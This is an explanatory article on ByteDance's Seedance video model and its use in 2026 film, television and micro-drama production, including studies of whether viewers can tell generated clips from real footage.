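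Color grading means adjusting color and brightness after a shoot to make shots match and give a film its look. It depends on color depth, the number of brightness levels a file can store for each of red, green and blue. Ordinary online video uses 8 bits, or 256 levels, while professional cameras commonly record at least 10 bits, or 1,024 levels. If a dark evening sky takes up 20 of the 256 levels and a colorist brightens it strongly, those 20 levels have to cover a much wider range, and the smooth sky can break into visible bands. A 10-bit file would have about 80 levels for the same sky. Curious Refuge gave no bit depth for Seedance, but its complaint refers to this kind of difficulty. People watching on a phone see only the colors the maker chose to post, so they don't encounter the problem.

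Unlike a viral clip, a generated shot in a film may also have to match the filmed shots before and after it in light, lens blur, film grain and costumes. For a beach campfire scene in the Chinese romantic drama *Zaochun Qinglang*, the crew lit the actors on location as if a fire were burning, then added flames generated by Seedance. The production team used the model for 918 shots with a total running time of 46 minutes, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a promotional article from November. The shots averaged three seconds, and many of the generated elements were backgrounds, such as the view through a car window. Generating a few seconds of scenery behind a real actor is much easier than generating a whole scene.

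It is also hard to change one detail of a generated clip. A director may like a shot but want the actor to turn half a second later. In conventional effects work, an artist can often change one element and leave the rest alone. Running a prompt again produces a new clip, in which the turn may be right but the coat or the background has changed. This matters less to someone posting on X, who can choose another clip or change the joke to suit the one they have.

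Some actions are hard to get right through prompting alone. The Korean director Hwang Se-jun couldn't get a model to reproduce certain details of piano playing for an animated short. According to Chen (2026) in *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers*, two pianists practiced for a week, and he filmed them from several angles as a reference for Seedance 2.5. PJ Accetturo runs an AI advertising studio and promotes Seedance 2.0 techniques in his newsletter, but in Wrapbook's *The real economics of AI native production featuring PJ Accetturo*, he discusses failed campaigns and why some projects still work better as ordinary shoots.

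Finally, a producer usually has to assure distributors and insurers that the production has the rights to everything in the film. Because ByteDance's training data is still secret, a filmmaker can't easily check whether a generated building or voice closely copies a real one. Pan recognized his own voice, but a producer who got a stranger's voice would have no reason to suspect it was copied. Ownership is also uncertain, because the US Copyright Office does not register AI-generated material without enough human authorship.

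### What changed by late 2026

ByteDance has since worked on several of these problems. Seedance 2.5 lets users edit a chosen moment in a clip and has better green-screen tools, which ByteDance presented as meeting the demands of film and advertising. In September the company added a draft mode that lets a team test a shot at 480p before generating the final version at 1080p. ByteDance calculates that this makes a five-second shot that takes four attempts 57 percent cheaper.

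ByteDance later gave a 4K version to 20 leading studios and directors on 22 October and opened it to developers generally on 16 November. A cinema 4K frame has nearly ten times as many pixels as a 720p one, so the resolution complaint from February no longer applies to the newest version. DoNews quoted early users who praised its close-ups, finger movements and imitation of different lenses, but ByteDance had chosen those users. The article doesn't give the color depth, so it's unclear how far the complaint about color depth still holds.

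The American director Jon Erwin used Seedance footage in a cinema film, *Young Washington*, before the 4K version existed. Hiru News reported that for a scene in which two men nearly drown in an icy river, his crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, filmed the actors in close-up, and used AI to help generate the wider shots. *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (D'Silva, 2026) reports that Erwin defended the method as safer and more affordable. DoNews credits Seedance 2.0 with much of the film's effects work, which Erwin redid in the last two weeks before delivery, and reports that one version of a water shot took about eight minutes to generate. Hiru News mentions only "a suite of generative AI tools", so Seedance's share is uncertain. Because the actors performed the close-ups themselves, the model didn't have to produce the subtle expressions that Curious Refuge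 had found weak.

Other effects professionals still keep generated pictures out of their finished work. Alexander Gorokhov of the Russian effects studio CGF wrote in November that audiences would not see a single fully AI-generated frame in its projects. His essay, *Seedance 3.0 и новые нейросети меня не волнуют. И вот почему* ("Seedance 3.0 and new neural networks don't worry me, and here's why"), describes using the studio's own AI tools to replace a green screen with a rough version of the finished scene. Artists then send such pictures to one another as instructions. For example, an artist might point to the one spot in an image that is exactly what the shot needs and explain that the rest is wrong. Gorokhov sells conventional effects and doesn't report testing Seedance, but the use he describes is close to the one McWilliam recommended at ByteDance's event.

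## Did Chinese video tools close the uncanny valley?

The boldest praise for the new Chinese models was that their videos now looked real. *China's new AI video tools close the uncanny valley for good*, a February 2026 Fast Company essay, argued that Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 had closed the gap that makes almost-human figures unsettling, and that AI was now producing video "truly indistinguishable from film".

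The essay's example of the earlier standard was only weeks old. Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026) describes *On This Day... 1776*, a year-long series of short videos from Time magazine and Primordial Soup, director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio. The videos retell events of the American Revolution on their 250th anniversaries, with photorealistic versions of George Washington, Benjamin Franklin and others. According to Fast Company, human performers supplied the voices and Google's video AI generated the pictures.

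Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, described the series as "thoughtful, creative, artist-led use of AI". It drew millions of views, but commentators called it "a horror" because the faces looked stiff and things changed shape unrealistically. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Uncanny Valley Forge!* thought that even viewers who hadn't been told the series used AI would soon guess. Fast Company's writer agreed about the faults and presented the Chinese models as the solution.

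This comparison is uneven. A viral clip needs only 15 good seconds, which its maker has usually picked from several attempts, while Aronofsky's series had to show historical figures talking across multiple episodes. The best-known Seedance clip shows two men fighting.

Longer stories made with Seedance are a fairer comparison. Ulanoff's TechRadar article discusses Hashem Al-Ghaili's *Time Traveler*, a five-and-a-half-minute film whose hero tries to stop a Vienna art school from rejecting Adolf Hitler. Besides the missing blinks, Ulanoff noticed plasticky skin and characters who all stood in the exact center of the frame. Emotions were absent or appeared as strange tics, such as a man seeming to sniff his pen in panic. Critics made much the same complaints about Aronofsky's series.

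Al-Ghaili made the film in a day for under $200. At the $0.30 per second that outside companies charged in the spring, $200 would buy about 11 minutes of video, twice the film's length. He probably couldn't discard many bad takes, so his film may be closer to the model's ordinary output than the February hits were.

The Star's *Chinese AI videos used to look fake. Now they look like money* (2026) had made a more modest claim for Kling on 7 February, calling its output "dangerously 'good enough'". The columnist had spent a few minutes making a realistic five-second clip of Japan's prime minister dancing.

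### Realism, unease and quality

The debate mixes three claims about generated clips: that viewers can't tell them from filmed footage, that viewers feel no unease watching them, and that they are worth watching.

A viewer can recognize AI video without feeling uneasy. Most people who saw Will Smith fight the spaghetti monster presumably just laughed. Someone may also find a face unpleasant and still believe a camera filmed it, since real people can look stiff on camera.

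A video can be realistic and comfortable to watch without being good. Security footage is real, but hardly anyone watches it for pleasure. Defector's *Darren Aronofsky's AI Videos Are A Fitting Tribute To America, I Guess* (2026) criticized the "ponderous, whispery" narration of an earlier eight-minute film from Primordial Soup and said a viewer might mistake the film for a drug commercial. Drug commercials are generally ordinary filmed footage, so the complaint was about the film's quality and taste rather than its realism.

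Researchers can test realism by mixing real and generated clips and asking people which are which. To study unease, they would have to ask how eerie the clips feel. Whether a film is worth watching is harder to measure, though it helps to know whether people finish it, recommend it or pay for it.

### Telling generated clips from real footage

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment. The researchers collected 1,830 clips of real events such as wars, disasters and public-health emergencies. They used nine video models, including Seedance 2.0 and Kling, to generate what happened next from each clip's first frame and a text prompt. Twenty reviewers then watched real and generated clips in random order, without knowing the sources, and labeled each one real, generated or uncertain.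 Three reviewers judged each clip.

Seedance was the hardest of the nine models to detect. The reviewers labeled its clips real in 51.9 percent of judgments and generated in 40.7 percent, compared with 47.7 and 45.1 percent for Kling. But they labeled the real footage real in 71.9 percent of judgments, 20 percentage points more often than Seedance's clips, which shows that they could still see a difference, though not reliably.

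Some Seedance clips were much more convincing than others. When all three reviewers labeled a generated clip real, two more people checked it. Of the roughly 1,750 Seedance clips in the study, 159 fooled all five people, or about 9 percent. If every Seedance clip had been equally convincing, only about 4 percent would have done so. A user who generates a dozen clips and posts the best one therefore has a good chance of posting something very convincing.

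The real first frame probably helped the models because it supplied the people and places. A clip made from text alone might be easier to identify as AI-generated.

Experiments with other companies' models produced similar results. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults on 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly but overestimated how they would rank against other people.

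In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people each judged whether 36 silent clips were real or AI-generated, and they were right 60 percent of the time. They identified Veo 3's text-to-video clips as AI only 43 percent of the time, but they also mistook 36 percent of the real clips for AI. The researchers had also chosen the best of several attempts for each generated clip. Veo 3 did worse with film scenes, which participants identified as AI 55 percent of the time, so a model's success with other kinds of footage doesn't show that it can imitate cinema equally well.

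Google made both Veo 3 and the tools that generated the pictures for Aronofsky's series. Whichever version his studio used, Google's technology could already fool many people with a short silent clip by the time critics mocked the series. Making convincing episodes is evidently much harder than passing that kind of test.

Length helps explain why. If a viewer notices an obvious fault in one of every ten 15-second clips, they have about a 10 percent chance of noticing none in a film as long as *Time Traveler*, which needs at least 22 clips. Real faults aren't spread this evenly, and a good editor removes many of them, but the risk still grows with every shot.

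Runway, an American company that makes video models, published a larger test, *The Turing Reel*, in January 2026. In it, 1,043 people each judged 20 five-second clips as real or AI-generated, and half of the clips came from Runway's Gen-4.5 model. Participants were right 57.1 percent of the time. Runway generated each of its clips only once and did not replace bad ones, which removes the selection effect that makes viral clips hard to interpret.

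Runway's headline result was that over 90 percent of participants "could not reliably distinguish" the clips. But Runway counted people as successful only if they judged at least 15 of the 20 clips correctly. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time would reach that score in only about one test in four. If everyone had guessed, about 22 people would have reached it, but 99 did, so some viewers could clearly see something that most others missed.

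The most recent result is closer to Fast Company's claim. *DF26* (2026), a benchmark from September, contains 271 real videos and 2,420 generated by seven recent models, each showing one person speaking in a setting such as an official statement or studio interview. People and detection software both performed near chance on the generated videos.

Liang and colleagues also found detection software unreliable, especially after a video had circulated. They simulated circulation by compressing clips, halving their width and height, reducing them to 8 frames a second and adding a news badge. Five versions of AI detectors caught an average of 46 percent of generated clips before these changes and 1.4 percent after.

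These studies support the claim that by 2026 many people could not reliably identify a short generated clip by looking at it, which is narrower than the claim in Fast Company. None of the experiments tested a finished film with actors, dialogue, cuts and a story.

### Faces and unease

The uncanny valley concerns human figures, so a convincing video of a flood or an empty street is poor evidence that a model has closed it. In Runway's test, participants judged clips of people correctly 58 to 65 percent of the time, but scored below chance on animals and architecture, at 45 to 47 percent. People have spent their lives reading faces and bodies, so they notice small mistakes in them more easily. *DF26* suggests that newer models have largely overcome this disadvantage, at least in clips of one person talking.

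Asking viewers whether a clip is real or fake doesn't measure how it feels to watch. In a pilot with 100 people, Xue and colleagues had participants judge where clips came from and separately rate how eerie they were on a seven-point scale. Someone could test Seedance the same way by mixing its close-ups with shots of real actors and asking for eeriness ratings before mentioning AI, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

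Later in 2026, Runway announced in *Crossing the Uncanny Valley of AI Media* that it had shown three short AI films and an advertisement to producers, actors, union members and others in the industry. It asked whether the films moved them, hooked them and told a good story, and reported that everyone thought "the films worked".

That is weak evidence about unease, because none of the questions was about it. Runway reasoned that viewers who care about a story stop looking for faults, which may well be true. But it didn't report any scores or the number of viewers, and it sells the technology. Runway also qualified the announcement's title, conceding that the valley has not disappeared and that AI video is only beginning to move through it.

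### ByteDance's ratings

ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, contains far more detailed tests, but nearly all compare the model with its rivals. The company designed a benchmark, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with media professionals. Automated tools measured qualities such as the stability of movement. Experts, including some from advertising and game production, judged more subjective qualities, such as beauty, without knowing which model had made each clip. Most scores were on a scale of 1 to 5.

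Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.75 out of 5 for movement in text-to-video, ahead of Kling 3.0 in second place with 3.10. ByteDance treated a score of 3 as usable, 4 as satisfying and 5 as delightful. Of Seedance's clips, 98 percent scored at least 3 for movement, 67 percent scored at least 4, and 10 percent scored 5. For Kling 3.0, the figures were 83, 28 and 0.6 percent.

In ByteDance's own benchmark, only about one Seedance clip in ten got top marks for movement. The benchmark deserves suspicion because ByteDance was testing its own product, which won nearly every category. But bias would probably have raised Seedance's scores, which makes the low figure more informative. If Kling 3.0 got top marks for about one clip in 160, it is hard to see why Fast Company credited both models with the same breakthrough.

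Seedance scored lower when animating a supplied image, averaging 3.35 for movement. Everyday physical reactions, such as objects responding to contact, averaged 2.87, below the usable mark, and groups moving together scored 3.00. These results fit Ulanoff's complaints about faulty physics. Expressions and emotions scored well in text-to-video, at 4.00 for movement, although Ulanoff and Curious Refuge both found emotion weak in the videos they watched. ByteDance's experts may have been comparing the expressions with those from other models, while Ulanoff was comparing them with an actor's.

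ByteDance also admits to faults that outsiders noticed. Its list includes small deformations, implausible movement in unusual situations, visual noise and distorted sound. When the model continues an existing video, it sometimes leaves people out or duplicates them, which seems to have produced the 12 identical musicians in Christopher Gwinn's restaurant comedy. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, the company also named "hyper-realism" among the model's limitations.

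In the technical report's most relevant test, ByteDance asked evaluators to tell Seedance's clips from real ones. The company used what it learned to adjust the model's visual style but did not publish the result. It may have intended the test only for internal use. But it published dozens of tables in which Seedance came first, so it would have had an obvious reason to include a figure showing that experts couldn't identify its clips.

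### Elo scores and the current ranking

Public leaderboards also compare models only with each other. In the spring, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gave Seedance 2.0 an Elo score of 1,182 for turning images into video with sound, against 1,168 for Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0. Under the standard Elo formula, a 14-point lead means voters should prefer Seedance's clip in about 52 of every 100 pairs.

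The prediction depends only on the difference between the two models' scores, so it would be the same if both had scored 500 points more. The votes also don't include filmed footage, so a model can lead the ranking even when every voter knows that both clips are artificial.

Sound seems to account for much of voters' preference for Seedance over Kling 3.0. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from around May, Seedance led Kling by 118 points, which means that voters preferred it about 66 percent of the time. On Artificial Analysis' separate ranking for silent video, the lead was 23 points, or about 53 percent. The two rankings use different votes, so the comparison is indirect. HappyHorse-1.0 led the silent ranking by a wide margin.

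Seedance 2.0 was still first on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* around August. It has since dropped to seventh on the newest version, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which includes models released as late as October. The ranges in the table are 95 percent intervals, and the prices are for a minute of 1080p video bought directly from the developer.

| Model | Elo score | Range | Price per minute |
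|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1,140 | 1,124–1,156 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max | 1,138 | 1,123–1,153 | $2.55 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | 1,121–1,155 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 | 1,115–1,149 | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | 1,111–1,143 | $12.00 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 | 1,108–1,142 | $5.76 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | 1,103–1,139 | $22.45 |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,000 | fixed | $10.08 |

The score ranges of the top seven overlap, so their order could easily change with more votes. Five of the seven are Chinese. Seedance 2.5 costs about seven times as much as MiniMax H3, from another Chinese company, but voters don't measurably prefer it. Based on its score, voters would be expected to choose it over Seedance 2.0 only about 52 percent of the time, though votes on short clips may not reflect its longer running time or better editing tools.

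Artificial Analysis fixes Kling 3.0's score at 1,000 as the reference point. Given Seedance 2.0's score, voters would prefer it to Kling 3.0 about two times in three, which is another reason to doubt that the two models reached film quality together. Kling 4.0 has since come out, but the leaderboard has no score under that name. *Seedance 2.5 vs Kling 3.0 and 4.0*, a page by the software vendor Neural4D, says Kling 4.0 supports up to 15 reference files and cautions that specifications are not a test of quality.

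### Whether the videos are worth watching

Ulanoff expected the strange physics and boneless bodies to disappear within a few months, but his complaint about Gwinn's comedy may apply for longer. Gwinn was inspired by Jacques Tati, the French director and star of the Monsieur Hulot films, whose jokes often depend on watching a situation slowly go wrong. Gwinn's short had almost no setup. Ulanoff felt that each scene began in the middle of a joke, like a trailer for a comedy that was "trying too hard for laughs".

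Sharper pictures wouldn't fix that, because someone still has to decide what the audience should know before the joke and how long to make them wait for it. Gwinn could have planned this himself, so the problem isn't entirely due to the model. But he left most of the dialogue to Seedance, and a 15-second limit makes people more likely to skip the setup.

The critic Charles Pulliam-Moore made a more fundamental objection in *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope* (The Verge, 2026). He accepted that Seedance's videos looked far better than much of what people had made with Sora, Veo or Runway. He thought the fake Tom Cruise looked a lot like the real one and moved so fluidly that it almost passed for choreography. But he still called the model a slop generator, "albeit a more fancy one".

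Pulliam-Moore used "slop" to describe how AI video is made, rather than how it looks, which is the usual sense, arguing that the process lacks "direct authorial or artistic intent". An actor who glances at a door has a reason to do it, and a director can ask for a different glance. A video model adds the glance because similar scenes in its training data contained one, so it may look meaningful although nobody meant anything by it. On this view, a perfectly realistic clip could still be slop, whatever detection tests show.

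The argument is strongest against the viral fights, where the user may have supplied little more than two names and a location. It is weaker against Gwinn, who made choices from the opening image to the final edit. Photographers and documentary directors don't plan everything in their pictures either, but people still credit them with intent because they choose what to keep. So the disagreement is partly about how many choices a person has to make before the result counts as their work.

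Pulliam-Moore did not apply his definition consistently. He concluded that AI video might lose its association with slop if it looked better and companies proved they could make it without stealing other people's work. Licensed training data would address the complaint about theft, but it wouldn't make a glance more meaningful. He also conceded that skilled filmmakers could make something "passable" by working around the technology's limits, citing Jia Zhangke's short film as an example.

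Audiences may care less about this than critics do. Runway reported that an AI-generated advertisement for a fictional watch brand drew over 100 million views on Instagram in 48 hours, and that major accounts reposted it without mentioning AI. When a few commenters brought it up, others asked what that had to do with anything. The figure is Runway's own, and an advertisement takes much less attention to watch than a feature film. But the response suggests that many people will watch and share an AI video they enjoy without asking how it was made.

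## Jia Zhangke's short film and the productions that followed

By 16 February 2026, the eve of the lunar new year, a quieter Seedance video called *Jia Zhangke's Dance* was circulating on X. In it, Jia Zhangke, one of China's best-known directors, argues with an AI copy of himself about whether AI films are dressed-up copies of human work or a new kind of art. The film reveals which of them is the copy, and the two then travel through a series of settings. Some of these recreate scenes from his films, according to Dao Insights' *Doubao and Jia Zhangke test AI filmmaking with Seedance 2.0 short film*. At the end, the copy suggests going to see "the new era", and the director answers, "This is my work."

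Jia produced the film but did not act in it. Both men on screen are AI-generated, including the one presented as real, according to TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* (2026). The shots are very short, but Pulliam-Moore noticed that the editing makes them look like parts of longer takes. People in the background sometimes vanish, and objects crossing the foreground hide some of these mistakes. Pulliam-Moore credited the model with hiding them, though Jia or his editor may have picked shots in which this happened. The film shows what an experienced director could get from Seedance, but none of these accounts gives the number of attempts, the cost or the size of the crew, so it is unclear how easy the film was to make.

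The short copies a real person's likeness, as the Cruise and Pitt fight video did, but this time with the person's consent. That consent removes the performers' union's objection but not the studios' complaint about training.

Dao Insights treats the film as a joint project between Jia and Doubao with a marketing purpose. ByteDance wanted to show that serious filmmakers, not just people making memes, could use Seedance. None of the accounts mentions a fee, but Jia's praise is better read as a partner's than as an independent tester's. He spoke at ByteDance's event in Cannes in May, and in September the company announced subsidies for filmmakers at the Pingyao film festival, which he co-founded.

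"I'm not worried about technology 'replacing' film," Jia wrote when he released the short. He pointed out that the camera was once unsettling too, and concluded, "What truly matters is how people use technology." Yang reported that in Cannes, Jia compared AI to a writer's move from pen to computer and said the model now kept characters and spaces consistent. These comparisons are reasonable as a description of a director's working life. But a camera doesn't need other people's films in order to work, and Jia's emphasis on use leaves out how ByteDance built the tool.

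Although Pulliam-Moore called Seedance a slop generator, he thought Jia's short was smoother and more coherent than almost anything on OpenAI's Sora app. He took it as a sign that many AI enthusiasts hadn't been trying very hard. TechRadar's writer dismissed the celebrity clips as slop but found Jia's film "a lot more human", despite its stilted dialogue and the unreal sheen on some of its images. Both critics were largely praising Jia, who would probably have made a better short than most people with a rival model as well.

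### Pride in China, fear in Hollywood

Other well-known figures in Chinese entertainment adopted the model within days. Yuen Woo-ping, the action director who choreographed the fights in *The Matrix*, used it for part of the end credits of his martial-arts film *Blades of the Guardians*. TechNode (2026) reported that he hoped AI would support "high-level action design", though he was speaking to Doubao, ByteDance's own brand. The state broadcaster's new year gala, the most-watched television event in China, also used Seedance and Doubao. Cheng's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* describes galloping ink horses and a Tang dynasty poet drifting across water.

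A New York Times article, republished by DT Next in March, contrasted this enthusiasm with Hollywood's fear and offered reasons for the difference. It cited a 2025 KPMG survey in which 69 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Many Chinese people are used to technological upheaval after decades of rapid modernization, and competing with the United States is a source of pride. One popular hashtag celebrated the praise Seedance was getting overseas.

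The article's other explanations concern limits on public complaint in China. The government promotes AI as a source of growth and may be suppressing more pessimistic views. For example, censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. China also doesn't allow independent labor unions, which in the West have been among the most vocal critics of AI's effect on jobs. Even if Chinese film workers were as worried as American ones in February, their worry would have been less visible.

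The American and Chinese reactions also came from different groups. The alarm in America came from writers, actors and studios, while the enthusiasm in China came largely from investors, social media users and filmmakers already using the model. Chinese studios also had less to lose from the most famous clips, because most of them copied American stars and characters.

Chinese performers objected within weeks, mostly to AI cloning in general rather than to Seedance. In March voice actors, including some from the animated hit *Nezha*, publicly condemned unauthorized copies of their voices. Many people who had posted videos using the copies then took them down, according to OECD's *Chinese Voice Actors Protest AI Voice Cloning, Content Creators Remove Infringing Videos* (2026). Another entry in the same incident database, OECD's *AI Disrupts Chinese Film Industry* (2026), describes "significant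 job losses" in the industry. Both entries are AI-generated summaries, and the second gives no figure for the losses.

In early April, the Actors Committee of the China Federation of Radio and Television Associations condemned training AI models on actors' faces and voices without permission. *Actors Body Hits Out At Rampant AI Cloning of Voice, Image* (Zhang, 2026) reported the committee's position that performers control their own images and voices, which is almost the same as SAG-AFTRA's. *Chinese actors under siege from AI fake videos* (Park, 2026), a Beijing correspondent's report for a South Korean newspaper, connected the statement to the spread of fake videos and to AI replacing actors.

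A larger dispute broke out on 20 April, when the streaming service iQIYI announced a database through which actors could license digital doubles of themselves. Its chief executive, Gong Yu, said more than 100 performers had agreed to join. Jiang (2026) reported in *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate* that several denied it the same day. TechNode (2026) reported that the studio of one of them, Zhang Ruoyun, said it had never signed any AI authorization and was taking legal action.

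Some experts doubted that the technology could replace actors. Wang Cui, who heads a research division at China's state institute for film technology, told China Film News that AI performers were still stiff in complicated emotional scenes and long dialogue, and could easily trigger the uncanny valley effect. Li Bin, a professor at the Beijing Film Academy, complained that the AI actors in current shorts all looked alike and were far worse than people at small expressions and at using their eyes.

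### The screenings in Cannes

ByteDance took Seedance to Cannes during the film festival. Its cloud business held an event there on 19 May, according to 环球网 (2026). Eight AI films made partly or wholly with Seedance 2.0 were also shown in the city. Chinese reports said they screened at the festival, but there is no sign that any was in the official selection, which the festival's programmers choose.

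Two of the Seedance works did get through a competitive selection. Both were vertical dramas, in the tall format of a phone screen, by the Chinese platform Chushou AI. They were among 21 works picked from more than 1,000 submissions at the Marché du Film, the film market held alongside the festival, according to Chang in *ByteDance AI films shake up Cannes*. Yang called this an "official" Cannes screening, which is true of the market's program but misleading about the festival's.

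*Hell Grind*, the film that got most of the attention, had only a private premiere. The American company Higgsfield made the 95-minute action fantasy and billed it as the first feature generated entirely by AI. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* corrected headlines claiming that it had premiered at the Cannes festival, and compared the private premiere to a band hiring the back room of a pub in Glastonbury. In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, the critic Bleasdale recognized an old publicist's trick, which works because few people check whether "at Cannes" means the festival or the town.

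Higgsfield had a lot to gain from the confusion, because a feature film is a good advertisement for its service. The company sells access to other companies' video models, including Seedance, and doesn't build its own, according to *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost.

### How Higgsfield made *Hell Grind*

The plot follows four street thieves who find an ancient artifact that gives them superpowers and drags one of them into the underworld. Higgsfield says that 15 people in Kazakhstan made the film in 14 days for about $500,000, of which $400,000 paid for computing. Its chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, who has a commercial interest in the comparison, said a comparable conventional film would cost about $50 million.

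The team generated 16,181 clips to get the 253 finished shots in the film's first 25 minutes, or about 64 clips per shot. At roughly 15 seconds a clip, that is 67 hours of video. The prompts often ran to 3,000 words and specified the lens, the lighting and even that props should not float. In February, by contrast, Ruairi Robinson said he had made the Cruise and Pitt fight with a two-line prompt.

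If the rest of the film needed as many attempts, the total would be about 61,000 clips. At the spring price of $0.30 per second, they would cost about $277,000, so a computing bill of $400,000 is believable. The 14-day schedule is harder to believe, because each of the 15 people would have had to generate and sort nearly 300 clips a day. This is not impossible, since one person can run many prompts at once. But the first 25 minutes began as part of a planned series, and the team may have made them before the two weeks started. Bleasdale also noted that it was unclear whether the schedule included writing the script.

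Mikhail Kumarov, one of the directors of *Hell Grind*, shares Rhett Reese's view that one person will be able to make a whole film. His own film still needed 15 people, and critics who watched all of it thought it fell well short of Hollywood's standard.

In *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes*, a review for the film site JoBlo, Chris (2026) found the feature tedious and worse than the weakest films made by people. The picture jittered, the effects looked like a long video game cutscene, and the characters' eyes made it obvious that they were AI-generated. He thought the dialogue was the biggest problem, even though the script was apparently the only part people had written. He credited the makers with keeping the characters' appearance fairly consistent, although one briefly acquired a British accent. JoBlo had published the trailer as an exclusive that week, which makes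 the harsh review more persuasive.

Barlow (2026), in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, was kinder. He saw the film in London in June as Higgsfield's guest and enjoyed the fights, which Chris had found weightless. But he wrote that nothing in it ever looked real and that the moments that should have felt human "still felt synthetic". One character who was about to die blurted out "Cool!" Faces that seemed to blend those of famous actors also distracted him. Like Chris, he considered the film a proof of concept, and he thought it had largely proved that AI could keep characters consistent for 90 minutes.

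Higgsfield released the film online in episodes, and only the first 20 minutes were available when Notebookcheck covered it. The site found reactions on Reddit and YouTube mostly negative, with complaints about the artificial look, choppy editing and weak story. The warmest reported response came from Chuck Russell, the director of *The Mask*, who said an early cut had made him empathize with the characters, according to TechNode (2026). Russell has announced that he will make two AI features with Higgsfield.

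Several established directors are combining Seedance with real performances instead. At ByteDance's event in Cannes, the studio SEEN announced an animated film called *The Furious Five*, which its co-founder Luc Besson will direct. Actors will perform in ordinary surroundings, without green screens or motion-capture equipment, and Seedance will turn the footage into animation. The German director Tom Tykwer used Seedance 2.5 for a single-take film of 10 to 12 minutes, according to DoNews. His team filmed fewer than ten actors in a real school, and the model turned the footage into a scene of a campus with several hundred students and an erupting volcano. Tykwer insisted on real actors because he thinks unplanned moments between people are what move an audience.

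### Seedance 2.5 and Chinese television

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. It makes longer clips and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files as references. Users can extend a clip repeatedly to make a video several minutes long. ByteDance said it had worked on skin, eyes, lighting and color to reduce the artificial look of AI video.

By November, ordinary television dramas were using shots generated by the model. Most of what is known about these shots comes from DoNews' promotional article on a 16 November livestream, held the day ByteDance opened the 4K version to developers. In the comedy *Xiaocheng Liangfang*, set in a small northeastern town, a seal lies on a bed in a fantasy scene that viewers discussed online. Quan Hongkun, whose effects company worked with Seedance, said that creating a seal like this with conventional computer graphics would take about six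 months, too long for most television series. His team still needed a design and reference footage of real seals, but no longer had to animate the seal frame by frame.

The same series needed a wide view of a snowy town, but there wasn't enough real snow. The crew generated falling snow and added it to the filmed shot, making near and distant flakes fall at different speeds to give the scene depth.

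*Zaochun Qinglang*, the romantic drama with the generated campfire, also includes a mudslide that brings the two main characters together. Filming one would have been dangerous, and Lu Beike, a director who took part in the livestream, said that on an ordinary television budget the writers would have had to cut the scene. The crew tried Seedance 2.0 while preparing conventional effects as a backup, and used the AI version. According to Lu, productions now try to keep part of their effects budget until late in the schedule, because a better model may come out by then.

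No independent review of these shots seems to exist. Quan's company was also an early user of the 4K version, and ByteDance offers film and television projects up to a million yuan (about $145,000) each in support. Outside coverage of the 4K release, such as EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026), mostly repeated ByteDance's description. The basic claim is still credible because it covers only a seal, some snow and a mudslide, which don't require acting.

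Independent users describe the tool as harder to use. Two staff members of the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) spent 12 days making one short in the style of *Dune* with Seedance 2.5 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to the site's *用 Seedance 2.5 拍《沙丘 3》，我们替你把 AI 短片的坑全都踩过了* (2026). A Hangzhou company spent half a year on an animated feature for cinemas and got stuck at about 20 minutes, according to *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*, an August report by TMTPost (钛媒体). Cao Yun, who works at the company, said the models could produce a good shot but could rarely match it to the dozens around it.

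Her colleagues also had trouble with resolution. They tested each shot cheaply at 480p or 720p, but the same prompt could produce a noticeably different shot at 1080p or 4K. The company lowered its target from 4K to 1080p and began penalizing employees who used too much computing power or produced unusable footage. Seedance 2.5 also followed instructions more literally than Seedance 2.0, which had filled in what vague prompts left out. Employees who weren't trained directors couldn't always describe the camera position and lighting precisely enough, and with their pay at risk, they went back to Seedance 2.0.

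A complete beginner can now make a much more modest film in an afternoon. For 凤凰网's *豆包、即梦、剪映终于合体！我花33元搓出了《最后一个上班的人类》* (2026), a writer with no film experience gave Doubao a one-paragraph idea about the last human employee at a company run by AI. Doubao wrote the script, designed the characters and ran the cheaper Seedance 2.0 Mini. The 48-second film took almost three hours to make and cost 33 yuan, about $5, though Doubao at first misquoted the price by a factor of ten. Friends thought the pictures looked quite good but agreed the music was strange.

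### Cheap dramas and thin profits

The largest use of AI video in China is the micro-drama, a serial told in very short episodes, usually for phones. Companies there released nearly 550,000 micro-dramas in the first ten months of 2026, or about 1,800 a day, and more than 94 percent were AI dramas, according to official figures in *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*, a November commentary from TMTPost (钛媒体).

The commentary credits Seedance 2.0 with raising the share of usable clips from 20 percent to 90 percent, but gives no source. The *Hell Grind* team kept fewer than 2 percent. Both figures could be accurate, because almost any clip that has no obvious fault will do for a drama that viewers watch once on a phone, while a director choosing among 64 versions of a shot wants the best one.

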